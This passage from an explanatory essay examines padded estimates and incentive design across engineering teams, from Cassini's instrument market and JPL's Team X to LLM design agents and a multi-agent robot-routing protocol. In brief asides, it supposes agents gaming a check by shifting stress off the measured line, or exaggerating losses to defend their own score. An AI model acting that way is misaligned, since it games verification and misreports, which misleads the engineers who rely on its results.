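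An unbiased subsystem keeps drawing until the total is certain enough. A biased one prefers a somewhat high mass, which leaves it room to negotiate, so it stops when its average falls in that range unless the systems engineer pushes it to continue. It still reports the actual average of genuine draws. The bias comes only from when it chooses to stop, so checking its arithmetic would not reveal the bias.

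Biased subsystems used between four and eight draws on average, compared with 25 for unbiased ones. The estimated total ended about 104 kilograms above the historical average of 1,497, compared with 14 kilograms in the unbiased case. Meluso and Austin-Breneman then varied the strength of the subsystems' and the systems engineer's biases, with 1,000 runs for each combination. The error depended mainly on the subsystems' bias, and a systems engineer who preferred low masses could do little to offset it. But the simulated systems engineer could only make the subsystems harder to satisfy, which led to more draws. It could not discount an estimate or ask how a subsystem had decided to stop.

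They report that removing the bias on both sides takes about 4.5 times as many draws, improves the subsystems' own scores by only 6 percent, and improves the system's score by 156 percent. The last figure is misleading because the two cases score the system differently. The biased systems engineer penalizes masses above the historical average much more than the unbiased one does. The biased runs would score about 0.97 out of 1 by the unbiased standard, and the unbiased runs 0.99. The 90-kilogram difference is better evidence of harm. The conclusion about incentives also holds, since the subsystems would do nearly all the extra work and gain little from it.

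### Rewarding the whole design

Another remedy is to change the subsystems' incentives. In the opening section's example, A tripled its reported cost, which lowered its true cost by about 0.9 and raised B's by about 1.3. If A's score also included B's true cost, weighted at least two thirds as heavily as its own, A would no longer benefit from that exaggeration.

*Changing Subsystem Information Strategies Using Weighted Objectives* (Austin-Breneman, Yu and Yang, 2015) tested a reward of this general kind, which weights each subsystem's objective toward the performance of the whole system. In simulations on a set of test problems, the paper found that this weighting may reduce the error that padded reports cause.

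A shared objective doesn't always have this effect, because the agents still use padded figures to work out what is best for the whole. In the engine example, suppose A's cost is (x − 1 − 0.5y)², B's is (y − 1 − 0.5x)², and both agents minimize the sum. Honest agents still settle at 2 tonnes. A's reply is now x = 0.4 + 0.8y, which is more sensitive to B's report than when A minimized only its own cost, because A also tries to build a structure that suits the engine B has described. With 30 percent padding, the coefficient on y rises from 0.8 to 1.04 and the masses grow without limit. With the same padding, agents that minimized only their own costs settled at 2.86 tonnes.

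## Instrument teams trading mass, power and money on the Cassini spacecraft

An agent can gain by overstating its needs when someone else decides how much it receives and relies on the agent's own figures. Ledyard, Porter and Rangel (1994) describe this as the basic difficulty of running a large research project in *Using computerized exchange systems to solve an allocation problem in project management*. Their work grew out of the Cassini mission, which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory launched toward Saturn in 1997. The project gave each instrument team a fixed allotment of mass, power, data rate and money, kept no reserve, and let the teams trade.

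### What a team gains by asking for too much

On most spacecraft, a payload manager hands out part of the available mass, power and money and keeps the rest in reserve. Wessen and Porter explain in *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad* (2013) that teams expecting a cut ask for more than they need. The manager can't tell which requests are inflated, and therefore often cuts all requests equally.

Suppose five instruments each need 22 kilograms and the spacecraft can carry 100. If every team asks for 22 and the manager cuts all requests in proportion, each gets 20. If one team asks for 33 instead, it gets about 27 and the others get about 18. If all five ask for 33, each gets 20 again, but the manager no longer knows what anyone needs. A team that dislikes its share can also appeal, which requires little more than the time to prepare a few slides.

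The reserve also gives teams a reason, later in the project, to look needy and to hide any surplus from the manager. Hanson (1999), in the mailing-list post *Re: JPL: Cassini Mission Status*, recalls managing the Cassini market as a graduate student at Caltech. He writes that projects usually held back about 10 percent and gave it out at the last minute to the teams that seemed most desperate. Matson (2010), who was Cassini's project scientist, describes an advantage in asking early instead in *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation*, because teams that struggle on with what they have may find the reserve gone. He adds that teams are wise to hide anything they haven't used, since a manager under pressure to rebuild the reserve may take it.

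### Handing out the reserve

The Cassini project first negotiated a delivery contract with the scientist leading each instrument team, and expert reviewers checked that the team could deliver what it had promised. The project then divided the whole payload margin, about 15 percent, among the teams. Each team owned an allotment of mass, power and data rate, and a budget for each fiscal year. The project guaranteed that any instrument delivered on time and within these limits would fly.

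Teams reported all offers and trades electronically. A trade was final once everyone in it agreed, although the project manager, the project scientist and the payload manager could each veto it. A team could lend money it didn't need that year and earn interest. A team with resources to spare could also give some to another team to prevent a problem that would affect it later.

Matson gives another reason for leaving these decisions to the teams. For about half a dozen of the instruments, effectively all the world's experts worked on Cassini's payload, so a manager couldn't get expert advice from anyone without a stake in the decision.

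Once a team owns its allotment, it has to offer something in return for five more kilograms, and claiming to need them is no longer enough. It also has a reason to declare spare mass, because it can trade the mass for power or money until launch, after which the mass is worthless. A team even has a reason to reduce the mass it uses. If another team would pay $50,000 for a kilogram, a team that can trim one from its instrument's housing for $20,000 gains $30,000 by selling it. Under the old system, the manager might have taken the kilogram and left the team to pay for the trimming.

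Secrecy can help a team in such an exchange, although Matson says there is "no advantage to secrecy." Suppose a seller would accept $20,000 for a kilogram and a buyer would pay up to $50,000. The buyer does better by hiding how badly it needs the mass, because a seller who knew could hold out for nearly $50,000. If the seller guesses wrong and insists on $60,000, the two miss a deal that would have helped both. Trading removes the reward for exaggerating to a manager, but teams can still gain by bluffing each other. Bartering teams have none of the payment rules, described in a later section, that reward truthful reports.

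### A trade among three teams

Wessen and Porter describe a chain in which one team gives mass to a second, the second gives money to a third, and the third gives power to the first. The numbers below are illustrative. For scale, the European Space Agency lists Cassini's plasma spectrometer at 12.5 kilograms and 14.5 watts.

| Team | Has to spare | Is short of | Cost of solving the problem alone |
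|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 kg | 3 W | $90,000 to redesign its electronics |
| B | $100,000 | 2 kg | $250,000 for a lighter housing |
| C | 3 W | $100,000 | $100,000 that it doesn't have |

A gives its 2 kilograms to B, B pays $100,000 to C, and C gives its 3 watts to A. A avoids a $90,000 redesign, and B pays $100,000 instead of spending $250,000 on a redesign. C gets $100,000 for power it wasn't using. The payment only moves money between teams, so the project saves the cost of both redesigns, $340,000. The payload's total mass, power and budget stay the same, and no manager has to know what either redesign would have cost.

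If A had sold its mass to B first, and C had then sold its power to someone else, A would have had neither the mass nor the power. It is safer for the three transfers to happen together or not at all. Finding such chains by hand is tedious, so Cassini used a broker and software. In the web-based version that Wessen and Porter describe, a team enters what it wants and what it offers, and the program looks for a match. If there is none, the team can offer more or ask for less.

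If a manager had held a reserve, the same three teams would each have asked for help, and A and C would not have disclosed their spare mass and power.

### The payload's results

All 18 instruments flew to Saturn, 12 on the Cassini orbiter and six on the Huygens probe, which landed on Saturn's moon Titan. The published cost and mass figures cover only the orbiter's instruments. Wessen and Porter report that instrument costs stayed within 1 percent of the initial estimates and that mass fell 7 percent below what the investigators had proposed. Kosmann (2017), in *On Coming In Under Budget and On Performance*, reports cost growth of 0.9 percent and says that all 12 teams finished on time after four years of development.

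NASA used a similar exchange for the instruments on Terra, an Earth-observing satellite. Wessen and Porter say these instruments also worked and arrived on time, citing a telephone conversation with the manager responsible for accommodating them on the spacecraft. In *Optimization of space system development resources*, Kosmann, Sarkani and Mazzuchi give an average cost growth of −1.55 percent for Cassini and Terra, which implies that Terra's instruments cost about 4 percent less than planned.

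The table compares this average with figures for other projects. The last two rows come from Kosmann, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2011), an earlier conference paper with the same title.

| Projects | Average cost growth |
|---|---|
| Cassini and Terra instruments, with trading | −1.55% |
| 26 sets of NASA science instruments, without trading | 73.77% |
| 28 NASA science spacecraft, not counting instruments | 46.04% |
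| Eight NASA science missions developed in the 1980s | 121% |
| 40 programmes in a 2010 National Academies study | 27% |

The eight missions from the 1980s also exceeded their mass allocations by an average of 24 percent.

### How much credit the exchange deserves

Kosmann and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the first two rows. But the first row contains only two missions, too few to show much about how widely results would vary if many projects traded. Those missions also weren't a random sample. Their managers were willing to try something unusual, and may have run their projects differently in other ways.

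The Cassini project also changed several things at once. Teams had a reason to stay within their limits whether or not they traded, because they were guaranteed a flight and the empty reserve could no longer cover overspending. The reviews before trading began may also have caught unrealistic promises that would have led to cost growth on another mission.

NASA had also restructured the mission, which affected the set of instruments, according to a National Academies review. The restructuring matters because growth is measured from the starting figure. Freaner, Bitten and colleagues (2008) point out in *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs* that a mission's final design can differ greatly from its early concept, so some of its "growth" merely reflects a low first estimate. Allotments negotiated after a restructuring and an expert review should be more realistic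 than early estimates.

The margin complicates the comparison further. If an instrument with an honest estimate of 100 kilograms received an allotment of 115, a final mass of 107 would be 7 percent below the allotment but 7 percent above the estimate. Similarly, a cost 0.9 percent above an allotment that included a 15 percent margin would be 16 percent above the estimate. If the other missions' starting figures left out the reserves that their managers held, this could account for about 15 percentage points of the gap, but not for most of a gap of 75 points.

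The fall in mass is also puzzling because trading moves kilograms between teams without reducing the total. If the payload ended up below its total allotment, some mass went unused even though every team was free to bid for it, which would be odd if mass was still scarce. Perhaps the chance to sell spare mass made teams very good at saving it. Or perhaps they had asked for too much at the start, in which case part of the 7 percent was never needed.

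Kosmann and colleagues also built a simulation of trading teams, which matched Cassini's actual cost growth to within 0.15 percent and its mass growth to within 0.264 percent. They then simulated 300 imaginary payloads, whose costs averaged 3.365 percent under plan, and counted this as further statistical evidence for trading. This evidence is weak because they had checked the model against only one mission, whose outcome they already knew. Simulating more payloads would make the average more precise but would add no information about real teams.

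The record shows that a project can give away its entire payload reserve and still deliver every instrument. It is much less clear how much the trades contributed to that result.

### What the teams could not trade

A kilogram is useful to any team, and moving one from team A to team B usually makes little difference to team C, but trades over the interfaces between instruments can harm C. If A pays B for permission to mount a longer boom, the boom may block part of C's view even though C never agreed to the deal. Vibration from a cooling pump can also affect teams outside a trade. A project could try to sell rights to "vibration", but it would have to define a unit, measure each team's share and work out which teams are affected. Matson's first lesson from Cassini is that both the traded goods and the rules have to be well defined, because uncertainty "kills" the system. The managers' vetoes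 offered some protection against harmful side effects, if the managers noticed them.

Cassini's experience applies only in part to a coupled design such as a wing, because only its instrument teams traded. Kosmann and colleagues call instrument teams independent market participants and the teams building the spacecraft dependent ones. For example, a propulsion team that bought mass for a bigger engine could leave the structures team without enough. When Kosmann and colleagues wrote, no project had tried trading among spacecraft subsystems, and they said their simulation would need changes to represent those subsystems.

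Trading also shifts the incentive to exaggerate to the earlier point when the project sets the allotments. A team that needs 20 kilograms but negotiates a contract for 25 can sell the extra 5, for $250,000 at the price used above. Under a manager's reserve, it would have had to hide the surplus. Cassini's reviewers checked whether each delivery was feasible, which catches a team that has asked for too little, but a padded request passes that check easily.

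Wessen and Porter discuss the same problem for markets in which teams bid with tokens. A project can give every team the same number of tokens, or base the number on past budgets or past use of the resource. They admit that no method is perfect, but argue that it is better to settle one dispute at the start than many later. Basing tokens on past use is flawed because it rewards whoever used the most last time. Wessen and Porter also give an example of a badly designed incentive, a rule meant to reduce near misses between aircraft by giving air traffic controllers a paid week off after three incidents in a month.

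With only a dozen or so teams, there may be one seller of power in a given month, or none. In *Inducing Liquidity In Thin Financial Markets Through Combined-Value Trading Mechanisms*, Ledyard, Bossaerts and Fine (2000) tested a possible remedy in the laboratory. Their system links several markets so that people can trade packages of goods, and participants learned to use those links. Packages help when the right goods exist but their owners can't find a direct swap, as with A, B and C.

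Trades don't help when every team is short of the same resource. If all 12 instruments turn out 5 percent heavier than their allotments, no trade can make them fit, and the manager has no reserve left. The project would then have to leave an instrument behind or find more mass. A team that expected the extra mass would have less reason to economize, especially if dropping its instrument would offend a foreign partner. Since every Cassini instrument flew, the project never had to show whether it would carry out the threat to leave one behind.

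### Other markets for space resources

Before Cassini's exchange, NASA tried a market for time on the Deep Space Network, the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft. Wessen describes this 1991 market in his doctoral thesis, *Market-Based Systems for Solving Space Exploration Resource Allocation Problems*. It never got past the experimental phase. Wessen and Porter say that people could see how it might work but thought the consequences of failure were too serious.

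A more controlled test dealt with space on the Shuttle, where a NASA committee ranked the small experiments that flew in the crew cabin's lockers. *A Market-Based Mechanism for Allocating Space Shuttle Secondary Payload Priority* (Ledyard, Porter and Wessen, 1999) describes a replacement in which NASA's internal organizations bid tokens for priority. A program then filled each flight by priority class, choosing the payloads that attracted the most tokens. In laboratory experiments, this tended to use lockers, power and crew time more efficiently than the ranking system. Most participants did better, often by a lot, while the few who did worse lost relatively little. These experiments compared the two systems directly, which isn't possible with the Cassini record, but the participants weren't managing real payloads with careers at stake.

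*A market-based conflict resolution approach for satellite mission planning* (Hilland, Wessen and colleagues, 2001) describes a market for planning a radar satellite's observations. The team chose the market after using a model to compare it with planning by human experts and two other methods. In later proposals, satellites would do the trading themselves. *Market-based task allocation in distributed satellite systems* (Van Der Horst, 2012) proposes a market for dividing tasks among specialized satellites that have very little spare energy. Golkar and Lluch i Cruz (2015) describe networks of spacecraft that trade unused storage, processing power and downlink bandwidth.

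Missions have been slow to adopt such markets for building instruments. Wessen and Porter wrote that two planned missions to the outer planets intended to use them, but in 2017 Kosmann still counted only Cassini and Terra. Wessen and Porter report that some managers thought the time wasn't right, and that NASA cancelled or postponed other projects that were considering the method, so its slow adoption doesn't show that it failed elsewhere.

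## Specialists around one table: NASA's Team X and AI engineering teams

The Cassini project divided its margin among instrument teams, which then looked after their own interests. Years before a mission reaches that stage, a standing group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) called Team X roughly estimates what the spacecraft will contain, weigh and cost. The group puts the specialists in one room, where they can see each other's numbers, an approach engineers call concurrent design.

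JPL set up Team X in the mid-1990s to find cheaper ways to develop missions, according to NASA's *Ice Giants Pre-Decadal Survey Mission Study Report* (2017). About 20 experts, each from the part of JPL responsible for their discipline, work at computers that share data on a common server, using tools their home organizations have designed and approved. Many of their questions involve several disciplines. For example, sending more data to Earth takes more radio power, which may require a heavier battery and leave less mass for instruments.

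### The shared model and a conflict over heat

The European Space Agency (ESA) opened a similar room, the Concurrent Design Facility, in 1998. According to *PEDRO-V* (D'Auria, Rigo and colleagues, 2024), the facility has stored the design's parameters in a program called COMET since 2022. Specialists enter the values for their own discipline and can read everyone else's there almost in real time. A power engineer who needs the heaters' wattage can look it up and know it is current, whereas the car engineers in the earlier case waited about six weeks for the stylists' latest surfaces.

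D'Auria and colleagues describe a five-day ESA exercise in which a student team designed a spacecraft to carry 20 small satellites to Venus. ESA systems engineers acted as project managers, and the team met daily to review the design. The thermal students began without a precise trajectory, so they based their first estimate on similar missions. Their estimate led to very large radiators to shed heat near Venus. The radiators took up space that the configuration students needed and made the spacecraft so cold near Earth that its heaters needed a much bigger battery.

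The thermal students then tried other coatings and passive ways of moving heat. The rest of the team made the spacecraft smaller and chose components that tolerate a wider range of temperatures. The radiators, the heaters' power demand and the solar panels all shrank. The thermal students changed their design because they could see the burden it placed on others, and the others changed theirs in return. When such adjustments aren't enough, the session leader has to decide, but can see the whole design while doing so.

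This example is encouraging, but the students had no interests of their own to protect. A department whose budget depended on its radiators might have been less willing to compromise.

### Why the sessions are fast

Stanford researchers John Chachere, John Kunz and Raymond Levitt, who studied Team X in the early 2000s, attributed its speed mainly to short response latency, meaning that little time passed between asking a colleague a question and getting a usable answer. That wait can be days in an ordinary project, because the colleague is busy with something else, but minutes in a Team X session.

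In the camera example from the section on rework, each round of redesign left about 67 percent as much work as the one before, so it takes 12 rounds for the remaining work to fall below 1 percent. That is almost three months at one round a week, but less than two working days at one round an hour. A session doesn't change the number of rounds, so a team whose rework grows each time still won't finish, although it will find out sooner.

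D'Auria and colleagues cite, without giving figures, a survey of organizations with concurrent design facilities. The organizations reported shorter studies and better designs, but also difficulties with large volumes of data and with communication. Organizations that have paid for such a facility are likely to view it favorably.

### A stage that hurt the mission

In 2016, JPL studied possible missions to Uranus and Neptune. The study began with another group, the A-Team, which compares many rough concepts so that designers don't settle on one too early, much as Toyota's engineers keep several alternatives open. Three of the four concepts that went to Team X included a solar-electric stage, a detachable unit with solar panels and ion engines that would push the spacecraft through the inner solar system and then drop away. Early work had suggested that a light stage could shorten the trip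 or deliver more mass.

During the first two Team X studies, the specialists found that the stage would be much heavier than the planners had assumed. For the Uranus orbiter, it came to 2,526 kilograms with propellant, more than a third of the launch mass. The team therefore designed another version that used only chemical propulsion. Both versions carry the same instruments and an atmospheric probe.

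| Uranus orbiter with probe | With the solar-electric stage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch mass | 6,886 kg | 4,345 kg |
| Estimated cost, excluding the launch vehicle | $1.93 billion | $1.70 billion |
| Launch vehicle | Delta IV Heavy | Atlas V 551 |
| Flight time | 11 years | 12 years |
| Time in orbit at Uranus | 4 years | 3 years |

The stage saved a year of travel but added about $230 million to the cost and required a larger rocket. NASA concluded that the stage harmed the Uranus mission. The Neptune mission kept its stage because no purely chemical trajectory in the study could complete it in less than 15 years.

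A propulsion team scored only on flight time would have counted the Uranus stage as a success. The problem appeared once power, structures, thermal and propulsion specialists had each worked out their part of the stage and could compare the total with the rest of the mission. The conclusion applies to the stage Team X designed. The study recommends designing a specialized stage in more detail, which might change the result.

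### What openness does to padding

JPL requires engineers to add margin, and they add it where everyone can see it. The specialists' best estimate for the stage without propellant was 1,039 kilograms. They added a contingency to each component based on how mature its design was, which brought the total to 1,303 kilograms. The team then added 183 kilograms to reach the 30 percent margin JPL requires at this point, for a total of 1,486. JPL measures margin as a share of the final figure, so a 30 percent margin adds 43 percent to the estimate.

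Because the estimate and the margin are separate, anyone can check that caution alone didn't make the stage look bad. Even with the stage's entire 447-kilogram margin removed, that version of the mission would still be about 2,100 kilograms heavier than the chemical one. Nobody could have calculated this from the padded totals that the aerospace engineers in the earlier interviews passed to each other.

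A standard margin also gives engineers less reason to keep a private one, and working in the same room makes it harder for them to add padding in side conversations.

Openness doesn't reveal an inflated best estimate, however. Suppose an engineer expects a structure to weigh 100 kilograms but enters 130. Adding 43 percent gives 186 kilograms instead of 143, and every column still adds up. A colleague would need to know a lot about structures to object, and the engineer may be the only structures expert in the room. Approved tools limit the exaggeration, but the engineer still chooses the inputs.

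Honest mistakes can also go unnoticed when assumptions are visible to everyone. Everyone could see that the planners were counting on a light stage, but the assumption lasted until specialists tried to design one. The A-Team's cost estimates were also about 20 percent lower than Team X's on average.

The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, independently estimated the cost of four of the missions. Its figure for the chemical Uranus orbiter with a probe was $1.99 billion, 17 percent above Team X's. Part of the gap arises because Aerospace chose a figure with a 70 percent chance of being enough, while JPL's had a 50 percent chance. Aerospace also expected the spacecraft and its operation to cost more.

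### Language models take the seats

Several groups have built engineering teams out of language models. Engineering.ai, the drone-wing system from the opening section, is the closest to Team X, with a chief engineer agent over four specialists. *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work by stage instead of by discipline. One agent proposes a concept, a second builds the 3D model, a third tests it and a fourth improves its dimensions.

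Other systems use a single agent. *DUCTILE* (Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) places one between a human engineer and the analysis programs that a company already trusts. The team tested it at GKN Aerospace, a jet-engine parts maker where Pradas Gómez works. *RocketAgent* has one agent that owns the plan and calls on "skills", which are packaged procedures with declared inputs, outputs and checks.

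All four leave the physics to deterministic programs, which always give the same answer for the same inputs.

| System | Who decides what counts as a good design | What deterministic programs calculate or check |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering.ai | The chief engineer agent, interpreting the user's request | Airflow, noise and stress |
| Guo and colleagues' system | The user | Stress and other performance measures |
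| DUCTILE | The human engineer, following the company's written procedure | Loads and structural strength |
| RocketAgent | Human engineers, who set requirements and approve major changes | Thrust, cooling, fuel and oxidizer flow, strength, and whether files are out of date |

### A chief engineer with nothing to settle

Engineering.ai could have produced a real conflict between efficiency and low noise. The user asked for a light, efficient drone wing, with a focus on low noise. The chief engineer scored four wing shapes, weighting aerodynamic efficiency at 0.6 and quietness at 0.4. Such weights can decide which wing wins. Suppose one wing has 90 percent of the best efficiency and a perfect noise score, while another has the best efficiency and a noise score of 80 percent. The quieter wing wins by 0.94 to 0.92, but it would lose by 0.92 to 0.96 if the weights were 0.8 and 0.2.

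The user had asked the chief to focus on noise, but the chief gave noise the smaller weight, and no agent had the job of objecting. The weighting made no difference in this case because the acoustics agent calculated the same noise for all four shapes at any given speed.

The chief picked the most curved shape, which had the highest lift-to-drag ratio, 28.9. But Xu and colleagues' system tested each shape at a different combination of speeds and angles, so some of that advantage may come from the test conditions.

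Aerodynamics and structures had no chance to disagree either, because the chief fixed the wing's shape, including its 12 percent thickness, before the structures agent started work. Kenway and Martins warned about this kind of handover. The structures agent tested 432 internal layouts, but it couldn't ask for the 15 percent thick wing that had been among the candidates.

All 432 structural simulations ran without failing, and the whole process took two to three hours. This shows that the software is reliable, but not that the wing is good. The optimization agent then proposed a wing with a predicted peak stress of 224 megapascals, based on a statistical model with an uncertainty of 51 megapascals. The best of the 432 simulated wings had a peak stress of 274 megapascals, so the predicted improvement of 50 megapascals, or 18 percent, is no larger than the uncertainty.

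### One agent and a company's trusted tools

DUCTILE's test was a routine job at GKN Aerospace. The engine manufacturer had sent new loads, and the agent had to prepare them for a strength analysis of a structure at the back of the turbine. The file format, units and some names had changed, and a separate instruction now required multiplying one force component by 1.04. A conventional script would have stopped at the new format. Even with that fixed, the script could have used the wrong units or left out the factor without warning.

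The agent handled all four differences correctly in ten runs out of ten. In another test, Pradas Gómez and colleagues told it to stop if the inputs didn't match the company's procedure, and it stopped every time. By their formula, ten passes in a row give 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is above 74 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it is above 99 percent would take 299 consecutive passes.

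They also used a language model to judge the results, and it agreed with the human expert every time. But all the runs were correct, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed just as often.

More worryingly, the researchers felt a stronger temptation during development to accept the agent's answer once a second agent had approved it, and they read the conclusion before examining the work. Planting errors in the agent's answers might help, just as airports insert images of fake threats to keep baggage screeners alert, but the researchers have not tested this.

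### A rocket that gave up some performance

RocketAgent had to resolve a trade-off in designing a small thrust chamber that burns kerosene and liquid oxygen and produces 500 newtons of thrust. The agent first chose the mixture with the highest specific impulse. It then evaluated 74 cooling designs for that mixture, and none met all the limits on temperature, pressure loss, strength and manufacturing.

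An engineer had agreed in advance that the agent could try a mixture with more fuel if this happened. With 1.09 parts of oxygen to one of fuel by mass, eight of 70 designs passed. In the first search, the agent found no way to make cooling work at the original mixture within its budget, but it may still have been possible.

The same agent was responsible for both performance and cooling, so it had nothing to gain by defending the original mixture. In a divided team, a propulsion agent scored on specific impulse would have had a reason to resist the change, perhaps by exaggerating the loss.

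Changing the mixture also makes earlier results obsolete, so RocketAgent records which results depend on which choices. In a controlled test, changing the mixture invalidated 24 stored items from 11 stages of the work, and the system flagged all of them. With these checks switched off, it flagged none, and in a separate test it accepted an outdated geometry file. The tests stopped before any simulation ran, so they show only that the record-keeping works as intended.

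The agent then used deterministic checks to choose between two injector layouts. Both passed the spray and combustion checks, but two measures of uneven oxidizer flow across the injector's elements also had to stay within 5 percent. The four-element layout met that limit, at 1.9 and 3.1 percent. The agent rejected the five-element layout, which scored 5.1 and 6.5 percent.

A deterministic check can still pass when its inputs are wrong. One strength calculation passed before the agent noticed that it had paired the temperatures with the wrong cooling design, corrected the mistake and ran the calculation again. The final strength check also counts only the stress along one chosen line across the injector's top plate. The peak there was 254 megapascals, below the metal's yield strength of about 350. A higher stress elsewhere would be recorded but wouldn't fail the design. There is no sign that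 RocketAgent exploited this, but an optimizer rewarded for passing might move stress away from the line.

The design exists only in simulation. *RocketAgent* estimates that the language model costs about 33 yuan, compared with 210 yuan for three hours of an engineer's time, but the estimate leaves out the cost of simulations and human supervision.

### Where the conflict goes

None of these four systems gives its agents objectives that truly conflict. In Engineering.ai, the specialists do the calculations and the chief makes the choices. Guo and colleagues' agents work on successive stages of one design for one user, and the other two systems have only one main agent. In the opening section's terms, these systems mostly do distributed analysis and keep the important choices in one place, as Alexandrov and Lewis recommended.

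Central ownership has a clear advantage, because an agent that gains nothing from a heavier structure has no reason to pad its mass estimate. But for the same reason, the good results provide little evidence of how language models would behave if each had its own budget or score to defend. Testing this would require, for instance, a structures agent scored only on weight and an aerodynamics agent scored only on drag, both with control over the wing's thickness.

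Putting one agent in charge also doesn't remove conflicts with people outside the system. GKN Aerospace shares the risks and revenue of the engines it helps build, but the engine manufacturer generally owns the model that produces the loads. If the manufacturer padded those loads, GKN would end up with a heavier part than it needed, even if DUCTILE's agent processed them correctly.

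## Language-model agents routing robots on a shared floor

The AI engineering teams in the last section kept the important decisions in one place, so their agents had nothing to disagree about. In their main experiment, Ilin and Richtárik instead divided the decisions among three language-model agents that plan routes for nine robots on a shared floor. Each agent controls three robots, and its objective covers only those three.

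The floor is a 16-by-16 grid with walls. For each robot, an agent writes a list of commands (up, down, left, right or wait), one for each tick of a 48-tick clock. Two robots collide if they are in the same cell at the same tick, or if they swap neighbouring cells. The global loss is the sum of the robots' arrival ticks, plus 100 for every collision. A robot that doesn't arrive adds 148 plus its remaining distance. An agent's local objective is the same sum for its own three robots, so it includes no penalty for collisions with other agents' robots.

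Suppose robots A and B belong to different agents, both must pass through the same cell, and each can reach its goal at tick 2. If both set off immediately, the loss is 2 + 2 + 100 = 104. If B waits one tick, the loss is 2 + 3 = 5.

Language models aren't needed to write such routes. Conflict-based search, an exact algorithm, solves both maps in the study, and in *Late Autumn* (2026) agents instead improve the code of a warehouse's planning program, which raises throughput by 22 to 60 percent. But routing is a good test because the exact solver makes it possible to measure how far each plan is from the best one. Ilin and Richtárik first considered software as the test, but good design keeps modules separate, so small programs rarely have strong coupling, and nobody knows how well the best program would score.

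### One round of the protocol

In general terms, each agent owns one block of a shared solution. Here a block is three routes. A round has five steps:

1. The coordinator freezes the current plan and shows each agent its own robots' routes. It also shows the routes of any other robots that the verifier has already found colliding with them.
2. The agents search in parallel. Each writes up to three answers, and a program scores every answer by the local objective plus a correction. The best answer becomes the agent's proposal, unless the current routes score at least as well.
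3. The verifier puts each proposal into the frozen plan on its own and calculates how much the global loss falls.
4. The coordinator merges proposals that cannot interfere with each other. On one floor, any two agents' robots might collide, so it accepts only the single best proposal.
5. Every collision the verifier found, including those caused by rejected proposals, goes on the list that the agents see in the next round.

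The correction in step 2 adds 100 for each collision that an answer would create with the robots on the list and subtracts 100 for each one it would remove. More generally, the exact correction for a candidate is its effect on the global loss minus its effect on the agent's local objective. Suppose repairing an output format adds 1 to the module owner's local objective but lowers the whole program's loss by 1. The correction is −2, so the repair scores 1 − 2 = −1. Leaving the format alone scores 0, and lower scores are better, so the agent now prefers the repair.

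If the corrections are exact, each agent ranks its options by their effect on the whole system, as it would with the difference rewards described earlier. The agents still search separately, but their objectives no longer conflict.

For step 4, the coordinator sorts the blocks into groups, called colours, so that no term of the loss depends on two blocks in the same group. The gains within a group then add up exactly. If there are κ groups, the group with the largest gain has at least 1/κ of the total.

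### How fast the gap closes

Let Δₖ be the gap between the loss after k rounds and the lowest possible loss. Ilin and Richtárik prove that after K rounds the expected gap satisfies

E[Δ_K] ≤ (1 − α)ᴷ Δ₀ + (B/α)[1 − (1 − α)ᴷ], where α = μq/κ.

In words, each round is expected to remove at least a fraction α of the remaining gap, apart from an allowance B for errors in the corrections. Three factors determine α:

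- μ measures how much progress is possible by changing one block at a time. If each agent found its best change, the separate gains would add up to at least μ times the gap.
- q is the fraction of the available improvement that an agent's search is guaranteed to find, on average.
- 1/κ is the fraction of the combined gains that the merge is certain to keep.

On the first map, μ was at least 0.43 at the start of every round, κ was 3, and the searches found 66 percent of the available improvement on average (q = 0.66). With these figures, the formula gives an α of about 0.095, so the gap would halve every seven rounds. Longer searches would raise q but not change μ or κ.

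The error floor, B/α, is the gap that may remain however many rounds the team runs. B is the sum of qδ* + δᵁ over all agents, divided by κ. Here δ* bounds the correction's error at the agent's best possible candidate, and δᵁ bounds the correction's average error at the candidate the agent returns. The floor is zero if the corrections are exact. Otherwise, more searching cannot bring it below the sum of δ* + δᵁ over all agents, divided by μ.

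The formula doesn't include errors at other candidates. This matters because a bound covering every possible route would exceed 10,000, since some routes run into other robots repeatedly. In the runs, the error at the best candidate was always zero. The error at the returned proposals averaged about 100 in the first round, which is the penalty for one collision that the agent hadn't been told about, and fell to a few units within six or seven rounds.

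The inequality behind the theorem, calculated from each round's own measurements, held in all 145 rounds on the first map and all 159 on the second. But the bound it gives is loose. On the first map, the bound on the final average gap was 254, while the actual gap was 5.9. Much of the difference comes from dividing by 3, as if the merge had kept only a third of the gains. Replacing the 3 with a divisor based on the gains the merge actually kept lowers the bound to 27.5. The bound's constants come from the same runs it describes, so it mostly explains past progress. However, constants from half of the runs also bounded the average gap of the other half.

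### Team against single agent

All the agents used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The main baseline was a single agent that saw all nine robots and changed one route per answer. In another version, three such agents searched in parallel and the coordinator kept the best answer from each round. Each method had 20 runs per map, except the team without corrections, which had 10. A plan counted as safe if every robot arrived without a collision.

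The table gives the average final gap and search time. The last column is for a larger task with 18 robots on two floors, where the team had six agents and the parallel search used six single agents.

| Method | Safe runs, both maps | Map 1 | Map 2 | Two floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 39 of 40 | 12.0 in 613 s | 19.5 in 538 s | 28.6 in 1,149 s |
| Parallel single agents | 37 of 40 | 18.9 in 326 s | 21.6 in 326 s | 21.4 in 517 s |
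| Team, best proposal only | 40 of 40 | 5.9 in 481 s | 7.2 in 482 s | 13.1 in 656 s |
| Team, best checked combination | 40 of 40 | 5.4 in 340 s | 12.8 in 310 s | 18.2 in 452 s |
| Team, unchecked merging | 39 of 40 | 5.0 in 601 s | 10.1 in 424 s | 15.1 in 717 s |
| Team without corrections | 2 of 20 | 313.1 in 326 s | 181.4 in 178 s | 494.5 in 382 s |

Runs stopped as soon as the plan was safe and within 9 of the optimum, so small differences in that gap mean little. The number of runs that met both conditions is more informative. The team that accepted one proposal per round met them in 39 of 40 runs, the single agent in 32, and the parallel single agents in 31.

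The team produced better plans because its agents divided the work, and it was fast because they worked in parallel. On the first map, the same answers given one after another would have taken 854 seconds, compared with 613 for the single agent. The team cost more, at $0.23 a run, compared with $0.16 for the single agent and $0.19 for the three parallel agents.

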